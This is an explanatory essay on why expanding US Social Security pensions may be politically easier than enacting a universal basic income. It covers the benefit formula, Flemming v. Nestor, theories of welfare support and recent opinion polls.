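# Why old-age pensions may be politically easier to expand than a universal basic income

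## What social insurance and basic income are, and what counts as easier to expand

Social insurance is a government programme that pays cash benefits for a defined event, such as old age or unemployment, usually to people who contributed while they worked. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular government cash payment to every individual, or every adult, regardless of income or work. The United States has no national UBI, but it has a federal social insurance programme, Social Security, which pays retirement, survivors' and disability benefits. In September 2026 about 71.6 million people received an average of $1,943 a month from Social Security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026).

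Americans are much more willing to expand Social Security than to start a UBI, and AI has made that difference more important in practice. In their 2019 paper *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges*, the economists Kearney and Mogstad listed the fear that robots and other technology would eliminate well-paid jobs among the main reasons for renewed interest in a UBI. As AI systems take on more paid work, governments have to consider how to support people who lose their jobs, and a UBI remains a common suggestion. If voters will readily pay pensioners but are reluctant to pay everyone, a UBI may never become law, however well it would work. But a large fall in paid work would also reduce Social Security's revenue and the pensions people earn, because the program gets about nine-tenths of its income from a tax on wages and calculates pensions from wage records.

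### Four features that separate the benefits

The main types of benefit differ in whom they cover, whether a person must have contributed, what other conditions apply, and who pays.

| Type of benefit | Who is covered | Contributions | Other conditions | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social insurance (example: Social Security) | Workers with a long enough record, and some of their relatives | Required, generally ten years of taxed work for a retirement pension | Old age, disability or the death of a worker | Workers and employers, through a payroll tax |
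| Means-tested benefit (example: Supplemental Security Income) | Elderly or disabled people with little money | None | Income and assets below a limit | Taxpayers in general |
| Non-contributory pension | Residents above a certain age | None | Age and residence | Usually taxpayers in general |
| UBI | Every individual, or every adult | None | None | Depends on the proposal |

Despite the similar name, Supplemental Security Income is separate from Social Security. General taxes fund it, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Social Security FAQ*, and most of the money goes to disabled adults. It is also much smaller. Kearney and Mogstad put its spending at roughly $55 billion in 2018, compared with more than $940 billion for Social Security.

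The non-contributory pension in the table can help separate the effect of contributions from the effect of recipients' age. Like a UBI, it requires no contributions and no proof of need, but only old people get it. If voters like it as much as they like Social Security, contributions probably don't explain their support, but the recipients' age may. If they like it much less, contributions look more important.

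The label "basic income" is often applied to plans that don't meet the definition. Kearney and Mogstad compared six American and European proposals. The labour leader Andy Stern, the journalist Annie Lowrey and the entrepreneur Andrew Yang each wanted to send $1,000 a month to every adult. Charles Murray, of the American Enterprise Institute, would start payments at age 21 and reduce them for higher earners, to no less than $6,500 a year. His plan is closer to a negative income tax, the economist Milton Friedman's 1962 idea of a guaranteed income that the government withdraws gradually as a person earns more. Chris Hughes, another entrepreneur, would pay $500 a month, mostly to working adults in households with incomes under $50,000, so his plan is neither universal nor unconditional. Only the philosophers Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght proposed paying all citizens of any age,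 at a quarter of national output per head.

In 2016, Swiss voters considered a purer version of basic income. The Swiss government's *"Unconditional basic income" popular initiative* describes a proposal under which the state would pay every resident, regardless of income and assets, and set no conditions. The existing Swiss system expects people of working age to earn their own living and gives targeted benefits to those who cannot.

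### How Social Security works out a pension

To fund Social Security, employees pay a payroll tax of 6.2 percent of their wages and employers pay the same amount, while self-employed people pay the full 12.4 percent, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). The tax applies only to annual earnings up to a ceiling, which is $184,500 in 2026 and will be $192,300 in 2027. Taxed work also earns credits, and workers generally need 40 of them to qualify for a retirement pension. In 2027 a worker will get one credit for each $1,970 of earnings, up to four a year.

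The Social Security Administration, which runs the programme, then calculates the worker's average indexed monthly earnings. It scales up each past year's taxed earnings in line with the growth of average wages until the year the worker turned 60. It averages the 35 highest years, counting any missing years as zero, and divides by twelve.

For people who turn 62 in 2027, the benefit formula then adds 90 percent of the first $1,340 of those monthly earnings, 32 percent of the part between $1,340 and $8,077, and 15 percent of anything above that. The sum is the monthly pension at full retirement age, which is 67 for anyone born in 1960 or later.

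Take a worker who turns 62 in 2027 and who earned exactly the national average wage in each of 35 years up to age 60. Indexing restates every one of those years at the average wage for 2025, which was $72,800.33 according to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*. (On a salary of that size, worker and employer each pay about $4,514 a year in Social Security tax.) Dividing by twelve and dropping the cents gives monthly earnings of $6,066. The formula then runs:

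0.90 × $1,340 + 0.32 × ($6,066 − $1,340) = $1,206.00 + $1,512.32 = $2,718.32

The pension at 67 is about $2,718 a month, or 45 percent of average earnings. The worker may claim as early as 62, but then gets 70 percent of that amount for life, about $1,902 a month. Waiting until 70 raises the pension to 124 percent of the age-67 amount, about $3,370. Cost-of-living increases are added in each case. For someone with an average lifespan, the lifetime total is roughly the same at any claiming age.

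The same arithmetic for two other workers of the same age shows how the formula treats low pay and gaps in a career:

| Worker | Average indexed monthly earnings | Monthly pension at 67 | Pension as a share of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage for 35 years | $6,066 | $2,718 | 45% |
| Half the average wage for 35 years | $3,033 | $1,747 | 58% |
| Average wage for 25 years, no other earnings | $4,333 | $2,163 | 50% |

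Under Social Security, a worker on half the average wage pays half as much tax as the average earner and gets 64 percent of the average earner's pension. A pure savings plan would have paid that worker half the average earner's pension, and a UBI would have paid everyone the same. Social Security therefore redistributes a fair amount to people on low pay, but someone who earned more always gets at least as much. In the Congressional Research Service's examples for workers born in 1960, the worker who always earned the taxable maximum had five and a half times the average earnings of the "low earner" and a pension about 2.7 times as large.

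### Whose money pays the pension

Many people believe that Social Security gives them back their own savings, and its design encourages the idea. The Social Security Administration's *Constitutionality of Social Security Act* notes that, in the popular understanding, contributions established an "earned right" to the eventual benefit. Groups that defend the programme use similar words. The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare's *History of the Federal Income Contribution Act (FICA)* explains that these programmes are called "earned benefits" because workers fund them through payroll contributions.

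Social Security has no personal accounts, however. Taxes from today's workers pay today's retirees, as Stanford University's *Economists share ideas to strengthen Social Security* (2026) explains. The Treasury credits the payroll tax to two trust funds, one for retirement and survivors' benefits and one for disability, and pays benefits out of them. When the tax brings in more than the benefits cost, the surplus goes into government securities. This happened from 1983 to 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's June 2026 summary of the trustees' findings. The resulting reserve is a buffer. The retirement fund held $2.34 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees, and had spent $1.45 trillion that year. Without further tax revenue, the reserve would cover about nineteen months of pensions for people who have already retired and leave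 nothing for those still working.

The law does not treat contributions as savings either. The leading case is *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and became eligible for an old-age pension in November 1955. In July 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party between 1933 and 1939, then stopped his pension under a 1954 law that ended benefits after deportation on such grounds. Nestor sued, and a district court agreed that the government had taken away an "accrued property right". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four.

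Justice John Harlan, writing for the majority, rejected the comparison with a private annuity, whose holder has a contract and has paid premiums under it. He called a worker's interest in Social Security "noncontractual". He wrote that benefits are based on the worker's earnings record and do not "in any true sense depend on contribution to the program" through taxes. The majority also thought Congress needed room to adapt the system, and noted that Congress had reserved the right in the original Act to alter, amend or repeal any part of it.

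Under the ruling, workers have no contractual right that would stop Congress from changing the terms. But people who meet the conditions in the Act still have a legal entitlement to whatever the current law provides, as the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Reform* explains, and a court could strike down a wholly arbitrary cut. The U.S. Supreme Court also accepted that the right to benefits is "in one sense 'earned'", because the scheme rests on a judgement that people who worked may justly call on the economy for protection in old age.

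President Franklin Roosevelt, who signed the Social Security Act in 1935, said that payroll contributions gave people a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions, and that with those taxes in place "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program", according to the Social Security Administration's history of the Act. *Flemming* weakened the legal part of that claim, but not the moral or political parts. An ordinary Act of Congress creating a UBI would put recipients in much the same legal position as pensioners, with a statutory entitlement that a later Congress could reduce, so any extra safety Social Security has over a UBI comes from politics.

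### Three meanings of "easier"

The claim that pensions are easier to expand could mean that more people support the idea when a pollster describes it. Polls measure this well enough, but it is easy to say yes when the question omits the cost. Even the Swiss initiative, a constitutional amendment, left the size of the payment and its financing to Parliament. "Expanding Social Security" is no more precise until someone specifies which benefits and whose taxes would rise.

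A stricter definition of "easier to expand" compares how much support each idea loses once people hear about the costs and the opponents' arguments. The Swiss government and Parliament warned voters that a basic income might lead fewer people to choose to work and would require considerable cutbacks or tax rises. Pension increases face other objections, including a higher payroll tax and a retirement fund whose reserves the trustees expect to run out in 2032. Survey experiments and referendum campaigns show this loss of support better than a single poll question does.

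On the strictest reading, "easier to expand" means that a law expanding the programme is more likely to pass and last. Legislators respond to party leaders, organised interests and budget rules as well as to public opinion, so a popular proposal can stall for decades, and a benefit can grow without much public demand. Congress can also reverse an expansion after passing it. The evidence has to come from the history of actual programmes, where cases are few and each has many possible causes.

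Which program counts as easier to expand can depend on which of these definitions is used. Pensions might start far ahead in the polls but lose most of that lead once a tax is attached. Voters might also be lukewarm about a cash payment that, once enacted, proves almost impossible to repeal.

### Comparing an old programme with a new one

Whichever meaning one picks, setting Social Security beside a UBI is an awkward comparison, because Social Security already exists.

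Congress could expand Social Security by changing one number in the benefit formula. If it raised the 90 percent rate to 100 percent, every newly eligible worker with average indexed earnings of at least $1,340 a month would gain $134 a month at full retirement age. The same agency would pay the increase using the same records. Congress would still have to find the money, but it would not have to set up a new program. A UBI needs eligibility rules, a benefit amount, a source of funds and a way to reach people who have never dealt with a benefits office.

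A UBI also requires a decision about whether to keep existing benefits, including old-age pensions. Murray's plan, as Kearney and Mogstad describe it, would fund the new payment with the money now spent on Social Security, Medicare and other programmes. Yang would have let people on existing welfare and social programmes choose between those benefits and the cash. Someone who rejects a UBI may therefore be defending a pension they already draw or expect, and could still like the idea of unconditional cash paid on top of it.

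Many people have a stake in Social Security, whereas a programme that has not started has no recipients to defend it. Social Security pays benefits to 71.6 million people, and about 185 million work in jobs it covers. Many of those workers have planned their retirement around it.

The raw gap in support between pensions and a UBI therefore combines a preference for one kind of benefit with the advantage of incumbency, which a programme has when people already know and rely on it. Separating the two would require evidence on how voters treat a proposed pension, or unconditional cash that they already receive. Much stronger support for a new pension than for a new UBI would suggest that voters prefer that kind of benefit. If an established unconditional cash payment were as hard to cut as Social Security, incumbency would be the better explanation.

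## Theories of why voters favour pensions over unconditional cash

Voters may favour pensions because they think old people deserve money more than other adults do, or because they expect to draw a pension themselves. Pensions may also have an advantage because they are already in place, since established programmes gain supporters and people resist large changes to what they already have. One well-known theory, the "paradox of redistribution", seems to favour universal payments, but on a closer reading it offers less support for a UBI.

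### Who seems to deserve help

Deservingness theory assumes that people picture who will receive a benefit and consider whether that person deserves help. The standard list of criteria, known as CARIN after their initials, comes from *Who should get what, and why?* (van Oorschot, 2000). People are more willing to help those who did not cause their own hardship (control), who seem grateful and cooperative (attitude), who have contributed in the past or are trying to now (reciprocity), who resemble themselves (identity) and who are badly off (need).

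| Criterion | Retired worker | Unemployed worker | UBI recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nobody chooses to grow old | Depends on how the job ended and whether there are others | No hardship to explain, but people who choose not to work get the money too |
| Attitude | Little reason for suspicion | Depends on whether the person seems to be looking for work | No conditions, so no occasion to show willingness |
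| Reciprocity | Decades of work and taxes | Some record, and probably more work to come | None required, though many recipients pay tax |
| Identity | The voter's parents, and later the voter | Varies with class, region and ethnicity | Everyone, including the voter and people the voter sees as outsiders |
| Need | Mixed, since many retirees are comfortable | Often high, because wages have just stopped | Anything from none to severe |

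A retired worker scores well on every criterion for deserving support except need. If need outweighed the other criteria, Americans would be expected to prefer the means-tested Supplemental Security Income to Social Security, which pays the most to people who earned the most.

Reciprocity may matter more for a contributory pension. Morgan (2006) argues that payroll taxes can raise a lot of revenue from a broad part of the population and remain politically acceptable because people see them as payments that entitle them to benefits. *Flemming v. Nestor* weakened the legal basis for that belief, but deservingness theory requires only that voters hold it.

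The theory is harder to apply to a UBI, because CARIN ranks groups and a UBI has no particular group of recipients. A voter might picture a neighbour who would stop working and live on the payment, and judge that the UBI fails on control and reciprocity. But the voter might equally picture everyone receiving it, and so have little reason to ask who deserves the money. The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Christian Albrekt Larsen have both argued that universal programmes give the public less reason to dispute whether recipients are worthy. Deservingness therefore predicts low support for a UBI only with an added assumption about whom voters picture receiving it.

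The list also doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, so a researcher can explain almost any ranking of benefits after the fact by stressing whichever criterion fits. Because pensioners differ from UBI recipients in several ways at once, researchers can't tell from the popularity of pensions which difference matters. Experiments that vary one trait at a time avoid this problem.

### What a voter still has to pay and still stands to get

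In *Why the Social Insurance Budget Is Too Large in a Democracy* (1975), the economist Edgar Browning offered an explanation based on sunk costs, which needs no moral judgement. A middle-aged voter who has already paid pension taxes for twenty years cannot recover that money by voting. When the government proposes a larger pension, the voter weighs only the taxes still to come against the whole future benefit. Galasso and Profeta (2002) write in *The political economy of social security* that the middle-aged leave out part of the scheme's cost because they look at it over a shortened horizon.

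Suppose that everyone enters adult life at 25, earns $60,000 a year until 65, and dies at 85, and that neither wages nor the population grow. The government proposes a permanent one-percentage-point increase in the payroll tax, paid entirely by workers, to fund higher pensions. Each worker pays another $600 a year. Because there are two workers for every retiree, each retiree gets another $1,200 a year, starting immediately.

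| Age at the vote | Extra taxes still to pay | Extra pension still to come | Net gain, simple sum | Net gain at 2 percent interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $0 | −$7,500 |
| 45 | $12,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | $3,400 |
| 65 | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 | $19,600 |

The last column adjusts for money being worth more the sooner it arrives. It gives the value on the day of the vote, assuming that voters could earn 2 percent a year above inflation on their savings and that all payments fall at the end of each year.

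The 25-year-old would do better to save the $600 privately. The 45-year-old gains, because the scheme returns about 3.5 percent a year on the taxes they have yet to pay. The 65-year-old gets a larger pension without paying for it. With interest at 2 percent, everyone older than about 40 gains, and they make up three-quarters of the voters in this imaginary country. Raising the interest rate to 4 percent raises the break-even age only to about 46, so nearly two-thirds are still in favour. A majority can therefore vote for a scheme that is a poor investment over a full working life.

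Galasso and Profeta give the general version, with three generations alive at once. If each generation is larger than the one before by a fraction λ, then for every old person, (1 + λ) middle-aged and (1 + λ)² young people pay tax. With equal and unchanging wages, a middle-aged voter who pays $1 now can expect (1 + λ)(2 + λ) dollars in old age, or $2 when the population is constant. That voter supports the scheme if this sum exceeds 1 + r, where r is the interest rate over one generation, and if the tax doesn't discourage too much work. A young voter pays twice before collecting, and gains only if λ exceeds r. In rich countries the population rarely grows faster than savings do, so selfish young people should generally vote no.

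Galasso (2002), in *The US Social Security*, calculated the return from Social Security for the median voter at American presidential elections from 1964 to 1996, counting only taxes and benefits after the election. It ranged from 5.7 percent in 1984, for a voter aged 43, to 9.8 percent in 1964, for a voter aged 46. Social Security returned more than the Dow Jones share index for the median voters of 1964 and 1968, about as much for that of 1972, and slightly less for that of 1976. Returns this high gave a middle-aged voter good reason to support the programme, but they don't show that such voters did the calculation or that it decided how they voted.

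As a population ages, there are fewer workers per retiree, so each dollar of tax buys less pension. This should make public pensions less attractive to voters. But the typical voter is also older and has fewer years of tax left to pay, which should make pensions more attractive. *Lessons for an Aging Society* (2004) put the median age of American voters at 47 and projected that it would rise to 53. In its simulations, the effect of older voters was stronger, so social security systems grew, although pensions did not necessarily become more generous.

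A weakness of the argument is its assumption that the scheme will last. Galasso and Profeta note that the models assume voters choose a permanent tax rate. But a later legislature can cut pensions, and a 45-year-old who expects that has much less reason to pay into the scheme. In *A Positive Theory of Social Security*, Tabellini (1990) dropped this assumption and asked why a programme survives when more people pay into it than receive from it at any given time. His answer was that young people care mildly about their parents and that the programme also redistributes income within each generation. A flat pension financed by a tax on wages benefits low earners of any age, so old people and poorer young people can form a majority in favour of it.

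Browning's logic also does little to explain why voters would favour a pension over a UBI, because the same people gain and lose under both. If the government in the example spent the same tax on a flat payment to every adult, it could pay each of them $400 a year. A worker would pay $600 and get $400 back, for a net cost of $200, and a retiree would gain $400. These net amounts are a third of those under the pension increase, so the 45-year-old would still gain about $1,130 and the 25-year-old would still lose about $2,510.

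A UBI looks even better for many voters when wages differ. If $60,000 is only the average wage, anyone earning under $40,000 pays less than $400 in extra tax and comes out ahead every year, whatever their age. Self-interest can explain why older voters would push harder for pensions, but it cannot easily explain why low-paid workers would vote against a UBI, unless they doubt that they would gain from it.

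### How an existing programme changes later politics

Policy feedback theory fills the gap that Tabellini identified by explaining why voters have reason to expect pensions to last. Its central idea is that a programme, once in place, creates beneficiaries, expectations and organisations that make it difficult to remove.

The political scientist Paul Pierson developed the argument in *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996). Scholars had mostly explained the growth of welfare states by the strength of trade unions and left-wing parties. By the 1990s both had weakened in many rich countries, yet Pierson found only limited cuts in Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden. He concluded that cutting programmes is politically different from building them. A cut takes something definite from people who know they are losing it, while the savings are spread across taxpayers who may hardly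 notice. People also tend to defend what they have more energetically than they pursue something new, so politicians who want cuts spend much of their time trying to avoid blame.

Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found evidence of this kind of defence among individual pensioners. Richer Americans are normally more politically active, but among older people, activity on Social Security falls as income rises, partly because poorer pensioners depend more on the programme. This pattern is clearest in letter-writing about Social Security, but Campbell also found it in voting and donating money with the programme in mind. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Campbell adds that this makes political participation much more equal among older Americans than it would be if they behaved like other age groups.

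A cut to Social Security provokes people who stay quiet on most other issues. A UBI may not have the same effect. It would have more recipients than any pension, but Campbell's mechanism works through dependence on the money, which would vary widely. A payment of $1,000 a month would be most of some recipients' income and a tiny share of others'. Retired people also have free time and an obvious common interest, while UBI recipients would have only the payment in common.

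Evidence that a broad clientele protects a programme is mixed. In an earlier study of the Reagan and Thatcher governments, Pierson found that means-tested assistance suffered less than broader programmes such as unemployment benefits and cash payments for children. Governments looking for savings were drawn to large budgets, and neither government wanted to seem hostile to the poor. The sociologist Kenneth Nelson later compared 18 rich countries between 1990 and 2002. Old-age pensions, unemployment insurance and sickness insurance together held up slightly better than means-tested assistance, but all of them fell relative to wages.

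Feedback can also turn people against a type of programme. Campbell's (2012) review cites Theda Skocpol's work on pensions for American Civil War veterans, a corrupt system whose existence hindered later social provision in the United States. Busemeyer and Iversen (2020) argue that many of the familiar feedback effects reverse where people can buy private alternatives. Someone with a good private pension has less reason to fight for the public one, and class divisions over social spending widen.

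Feedback is also hard to distinguish from selection. Programmes that voters liked from the start are the ones that survive and gain many beneficiaries. Social Security's defenders may therefore be a result of its popularity as well as a cause.

### Attachment to the status quo, and small steps

Being the existing policy could help pensions even if nobody organised to defend them. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named "status quo bias" in 1988, after experiments in which people chose an option more often when it was presented as the existing arrangement. An American with no view on whether pensions are better than universal cash may still lean towards pensions because they already exist.

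Nor does the bias have to be irrational. In 1991 the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik described a reform that would give 51 of 100 voters $5 each and cost the other 49 voters $1 each. It should pass. But suppose that only 49 of the winners know who they are. The remaining 51 voters know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, so each expects an average loss:

(2 × $5 − 49 × $1) ÷ 51 = −$0.76

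All 51 vote against the reform and it fails, even though a majority would have voted to keep it had it passed. A UBI fits this example well because a household can't tell whether it would gain until it knows the size of the payment, the taxes that will fund it and which existing benefits will disappear. A more generous Social Security formula leaves households much less uncertain about whether they would gain.

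Pensions can also be expanded in small steps. A payroll tax increase of a tenth of a percentage point costs a worker on $60,000 about $60 a year if the worker bears all of it, and the extra pension is useful straight away because it adds to an income that retirees already live on. A government could start a UBI at $20 a month just as easily, but that would not let people get by without a job, which is what most supporters want from a UBI. Advocates therefore tend to propose a large payment from the start, and voters see the large tax needed to fund it.

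Status quo bias can explain only part of the preference for pensions. It works against any new programme, including a new kind of pension, and it also predicts that people would want to keep a UBI once they had one. Gradual expansion may also stop. In the model in *A Median Voter Model of Social Security* (Boadway and Wildasin, 1989), the amount of social security that each voter wants falls as the amount already in place rises. If so, a large pension system would be easy to keep, but voters would have less reason to ask for more.

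### The paradox of redistribution

A UBI's breadth ought to work in its favour, even if incumbency and deservingness work against it. The best-known argument for broad programmes comes from the Swedish sociologists Korpi and Palme (1998), in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality*. They argue that a programme's budget depends on how many voters support it. If the budget were fixed, giving all of it to the poor would help them most. But when only the poor benefit, better-off workers and the middle class pay and get nothing back, which gives them a reason to side with each other against the poor, who are left "to trust in the altruism of the more fortunate".

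A broad programme can give the poor more than a targeted one if it wins enough support for a larger budget. In a hypothetical example, a targeted programme that spends 2 percent of national income and sends 80 percent of its budget to the poorest fifth gives them 1.6 percent of national income. A broad programme that sends them only a quarter of its budget gives them 2.5 percent if it wins enough support to spend 10 percent of national income.

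It is easy to read this as a case for a UBI, since nothing is broader than a payment to everyone. But Korpi and Palme did not divide welfare states simply into targeted and universal. They distinguished four models:

- The targeted model pays modest benefits to people who pass a means test.
- The basic security model pays low, flat-rate benefits to a broad population.
- The corporatist model runs separate earnings-related schemes for different occupations.
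- The encompassing model gives everyone a basic benefit and adds earnings-related benefits for people who work, all inside the same institutions.

Korpi and Palme expected the encompassing model to win the widest support. Its benefits are high enough that well-paid employees have little need of private insurance, so they want the public system to be good, and poorer people gain from their influence. A UBI on its own is much closer to the basic security model, which pays flat-rate benefits. Korpi and Palme thought such benefits would leave the middle class to protect its standard of living privately and lose interest in the public scheme. In the abstract of their paper, they warn against pursuing equality through "equal public transfers to all", as well as giving their better-known warning against targeting.

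Social Security has some features of the encompassing model, since most workers belong to one earnings-related scheme that also helps the low-paid. Social Security and a UBI together would resemble that model more than either does alone, but replacing Social Security with a UBI would move the United States away from it.

#### Later tests

Korpi and Palme compared the pension and sickness insurance systems of rich countries, with income data for 11 of them from around 1985. They found that countries with less targeting spent more and had less poverty and inequality. But they lacked the data to test the two links that matter most here: whether broad programmes create cross-class coalitions, and whether such coalitions enlarge the budget.

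In 2011, the sociologist Lane Kenworthy examined the same countries over time. He found the original pattern in 1985, but it faded over the next two decades and had gone by 2005. Denmark had become more selective without redistributing less, while the American system had become more universal as its old-age pensions matured. Marx and colleagues (2016) revisited the question with a larger group of 25 countries. Poverty and Social Exclusion's *Benefits targeting 'weakly linked' to redistribution* summarises an earlier version of that work, which found that the link between targeting and redistribution was "very weak" and that, if anything, more targeting went with more redistribution, especially in high-spending countries.

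Other researchers blamed the way targeting and universalism were measured. A country can have a good deal of both, though they are usually treated as opposites. When David Brady and Amie Bostic measured them separately in 2015, they found that universalism and, to their surprise, targeting on low incomes were both associated with higher spending. Targeting was also associated with lower public support for redistribution, as Korpi and Palme would have expected. Jacques and Noël, in *Targeting within universalism*, also treat the two as separate dimensions. They argue that the age orientation of benefits affects how much reaches the poor more than means-testing does, and that targeting within a universal system redistributes better than targeting alone and costs less than pure universalism.

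There is better evidence for the correlation between breadth and spending than for the proposed mechanism, that broad programmes unite the classes. If they did, the gap in opinion between richer and poorer people should be smaller in countries with universal systems, but Stefan Svallfors and other comparative opinion researchers have mostly found similar class divisions in all types of welfare state. Support for public pensions and health care is also high almost everywhere, including in countries that rely heavily on means tests for other benefits. A theory in which the design of the whole system shapes opinion does not easily explain this, which suggests that something about old age and illness itself affects support.

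One later result is more encouraging for a UBI. Garcia-Fuente (2021), in *The Paradox of Redistribution in Time*, examined 53 countries between 1967 and 2018 and found that social spending grows as the overlap between taxpayers and benefit recipients increases. A UBI would go to everyone, so the overlap would be as large as possible. But the study compares whole welfare states, most of which grew by adding pensions and other insurance. None had a national UBI, so the data cannot show whether unconditional cash for working-age adults would benefit from the same overlap.

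In a 1991 exchange, Skocpol argued that programmes for the poor alone rarely last in the United States, and favoured universal programmes that gave extra help to the poor. Robert Greenstein, an American budget expert, replied that universal coverage was not decisive. Targeted programmes had done well when they served groups that the public thought deserving, had some link to work, and did not give cash to able-bodied people. A UBI is universal, but it has no link to work and gives cash to every able-bodied adult.

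### What the theories predict for four benefits

The theories all predict that an existing contributory pension will be popular, so its popularity is little help in choosing between them. Their predictions differ more for a non-contributory pension. On Browning's argument, it should be about as attractive as a contributory pension of the same average size. If reciprocity matters, it should be somewhat less popular, and Korpi and Palme would expect a flat-rate one to lose the interest of the middle class. Support for unemployment insurance can help separate the effect of past contributions from that of old age, because recipients have usually paid in but are young enough to work.

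| Theory | Contributory pension | Non-contributory pension | Unemployment insurance | UBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deservingness | High support | High, but lower than for a contributory pension | Moderate, and higher for people who lost work through no fault of their own | Low if voters picture people who choose not to work, otherwise uncertain |
| Life-cycle self-interest | Support rises with age, and the young oppose | Same age pattern, with more support from low earners | Support from people whose jobs are at risk, little from pensioners | Same age pattern with less at stake; low earners in favour, high earners against |
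| Policy feedback | Hard to cut once many people rely on it | Hard to cut once many people rely on it | Weaker defence, because most recipients soon leave | No defenders before enactment, possibly many afterwards |
| Status quo bias and small steps | Easy to enlarge where it exists | Easy to enlarge where it exists, hard to introduce | Easy to enlarge where it exists | Hard to introduce, especially at full size, and hard to repeal |
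| Paradox of redistribution | Widest coalition, if benefits rise with earnings and cover all classes | Narrower if flat and low, because the middle class saves privately | Wide if benefits rise with earnings | Wider than for a means-tested benefit, narrower than for earnings-related insurance |

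## Opinion polls on Social Security and basic income, before and after the cost is stated

When pollsters asked Americans in general terms in 2026, between 61 and 72 percent wanted larger Social Security benefits or more federal spending on the programme. In polls from 2025 and 2026, between 23 and 32 percent supported a UBI. Few of these questions mentioned a tax. When a poll states Social Security's cost in dollars, most people say they would not pay what the programme needs, even to prevent a cut. None of these polls states an equivalent cost for a UBI, so it is unclear how much of Social Security's lead would remain if respondents were told the cost of both.

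### How large the gap is

The most detailed recent poll on Social Security comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has long argued for cutting back the programme. YouGov, a polling firm, surveyed 2,000 adults for Cato in October 2025, and Cato published the results in December. The poll found that 83 percent had a favourable view of Social Security, including 82 percent of Republicans and 90 percent of Democrats.

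Most Americans want Social Security expanded. In mid-May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 67 percent thought benefits should rise and only 2 percent thought they should fall. A week later, YouGov (2026) found 72 percent in favour of more federal spending on the programme. The lowest figure comes from a research group, the National Institute on Retirement Security (NIRS). Its *Americans’ Views of Social Security* (2026) puts support for expansion at 61 percent, up from 50 percent in 2020 and 52 percent in 2023.

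In three surveys that the magazine *The Argument* ran between February and April 2026, 56 percent of self-described economic conservatives wanted the government to spend more on Social Security (Jain, 2026, *One policy that unites liberals and conservatives*). AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, found in July 2026 that 95 percent of adults consider the programme important and 91 percent want Congress to protect it. The AARP figures are weaker evidence of support, because the questions gave people no reason to say no.

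Support for a UBI is much lower. In July 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, asked likely voters about paying every adult a set monthly amount regardless of income or work, and told them that the programme "would require significant government funding". Its *Welfare Poll* (2026) found 32 percent in favour and 50 percent opposed. AP-NORC's *Many Believe Poverty and Homelessness Are Increasing* (2025) found even lower support, with 23 percent in favour and 46 percent opposed, but that question offered "neither" as an answer. Support was higher in Pew Research Center's *More Americans oppose than favor the government providing a universal basic income* (2020), which reported 45 percent in favour of $1,000 a month and 54 percent opposed.

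| UBI poll | Sample | What people were asked about | For | Against | Neither, or no answer either way | For, among people who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July–August 2020 | 5,501 adults | About $1,000 a month for all adult citizens, working or not | 45% | 54% | 1% | 45% |
| AP-NORC, August 2025 | 1,121 adults | "Providing a universal basic income", with no definition | 23% | 46% | 29% | 33% |
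| Manhattan Institute, July 2026 | 1,121 likely voters | A monthly payment to every adult, at significant cost | 32% | 50% | 17% | 39% |
| Manhattan Institute, July 2026 | The same voters | The same payment, replacing most welfare programmes | 30% | 52% | 18% | 37% |

Leaving out undecided respondents removes nearly half of the spread between these polls, and wording probably accounts for some of the rest. The Washington Examiner's *Just 26% of American voters support a universal basic income* reports a 2019 poll by NPR and Marist in which 26 percent backed a payment of $1,000 a month, the same amount that got 45 percent in Pew's poll a year later. The pandemic and the government's emergency cheques came between the two polls. A fall from 45 percent in 2020 to 32 percent in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that Americans have become less supportive of a basic income.

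The type of sample does not explain the gap in support between pensions and a UBI, because AARP and AP-NORC both used AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits from randomly chosen households. On that panel, 91 percent wanted Congress to protect Social Security and 23 percent favoured a UBI. People who reject a UBI may still support helping the poor. In AP-NORC's poll, 54 percent said the government spends too little on people in need, and 54 percent wanted to expand the child tax credit for very low-income families, while 13 percent opposed expanding it.

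Subtracting one percentage from the other gives only a rough idea of the gap, because Social Security has the advantage of already existing and none of these pollsters asked the same people about both programmes using the same wording. The NIRS survey also left out adults under 25, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 61% Support Expanding U.S. Social Security Benefits* (2026), and the youngest adults are the least attached to Social Security.

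The 61 percent who wanted expansion in the NIRS survey disagreed about who should get the extra money. About half of them, or 31 percent of the whole sample, wanted larger benefits for everyone, while the other 30 percent would leave out wealthier households. The share who preferred more money for every pensioner was about the same as the share of likely voters who supported a UBI in the Manhattan Institute's poll. Some people who would exclude the wealthy might still accept a general increase if Congress offered nothing else, but universality doesn't seem to be their reason for supporting expansion.

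A UBI also divides the parties more than Social Security does. Arm and Abramson (2026), in *American Attitudes on Welfare, Waste, Crime, and the Political Environment*, report that Democrats backed a UBI by 51 to 33 percent in the Manhattan Institute's poll, while Republicans opposed it by 70 to 17 percent. The party gap in support is 34 points, compared with 8 points for favourable views of Social Security. AP-NORC found that even Democrats were closely split on a UBI, at 36 to 34 percent.

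### A benefit that people think they have paid for

Americans seem to judge pensions by different standards than other government help. In a Manhattan Institute poll, likely voters said by 67 to 24 percent that assistance should go to people who truly can't provide for themselves rather than to everyone. By 80 to 10 percent, they thought that benefits such as food, housing or health care help low-income households more than cash does. Social Security pays cash, even to millionaires, yet 67 percent of adults in a Cato poll opposed limiting it to old people in financial need, and 86 percent said that everyone who has paid in should receive benefits.

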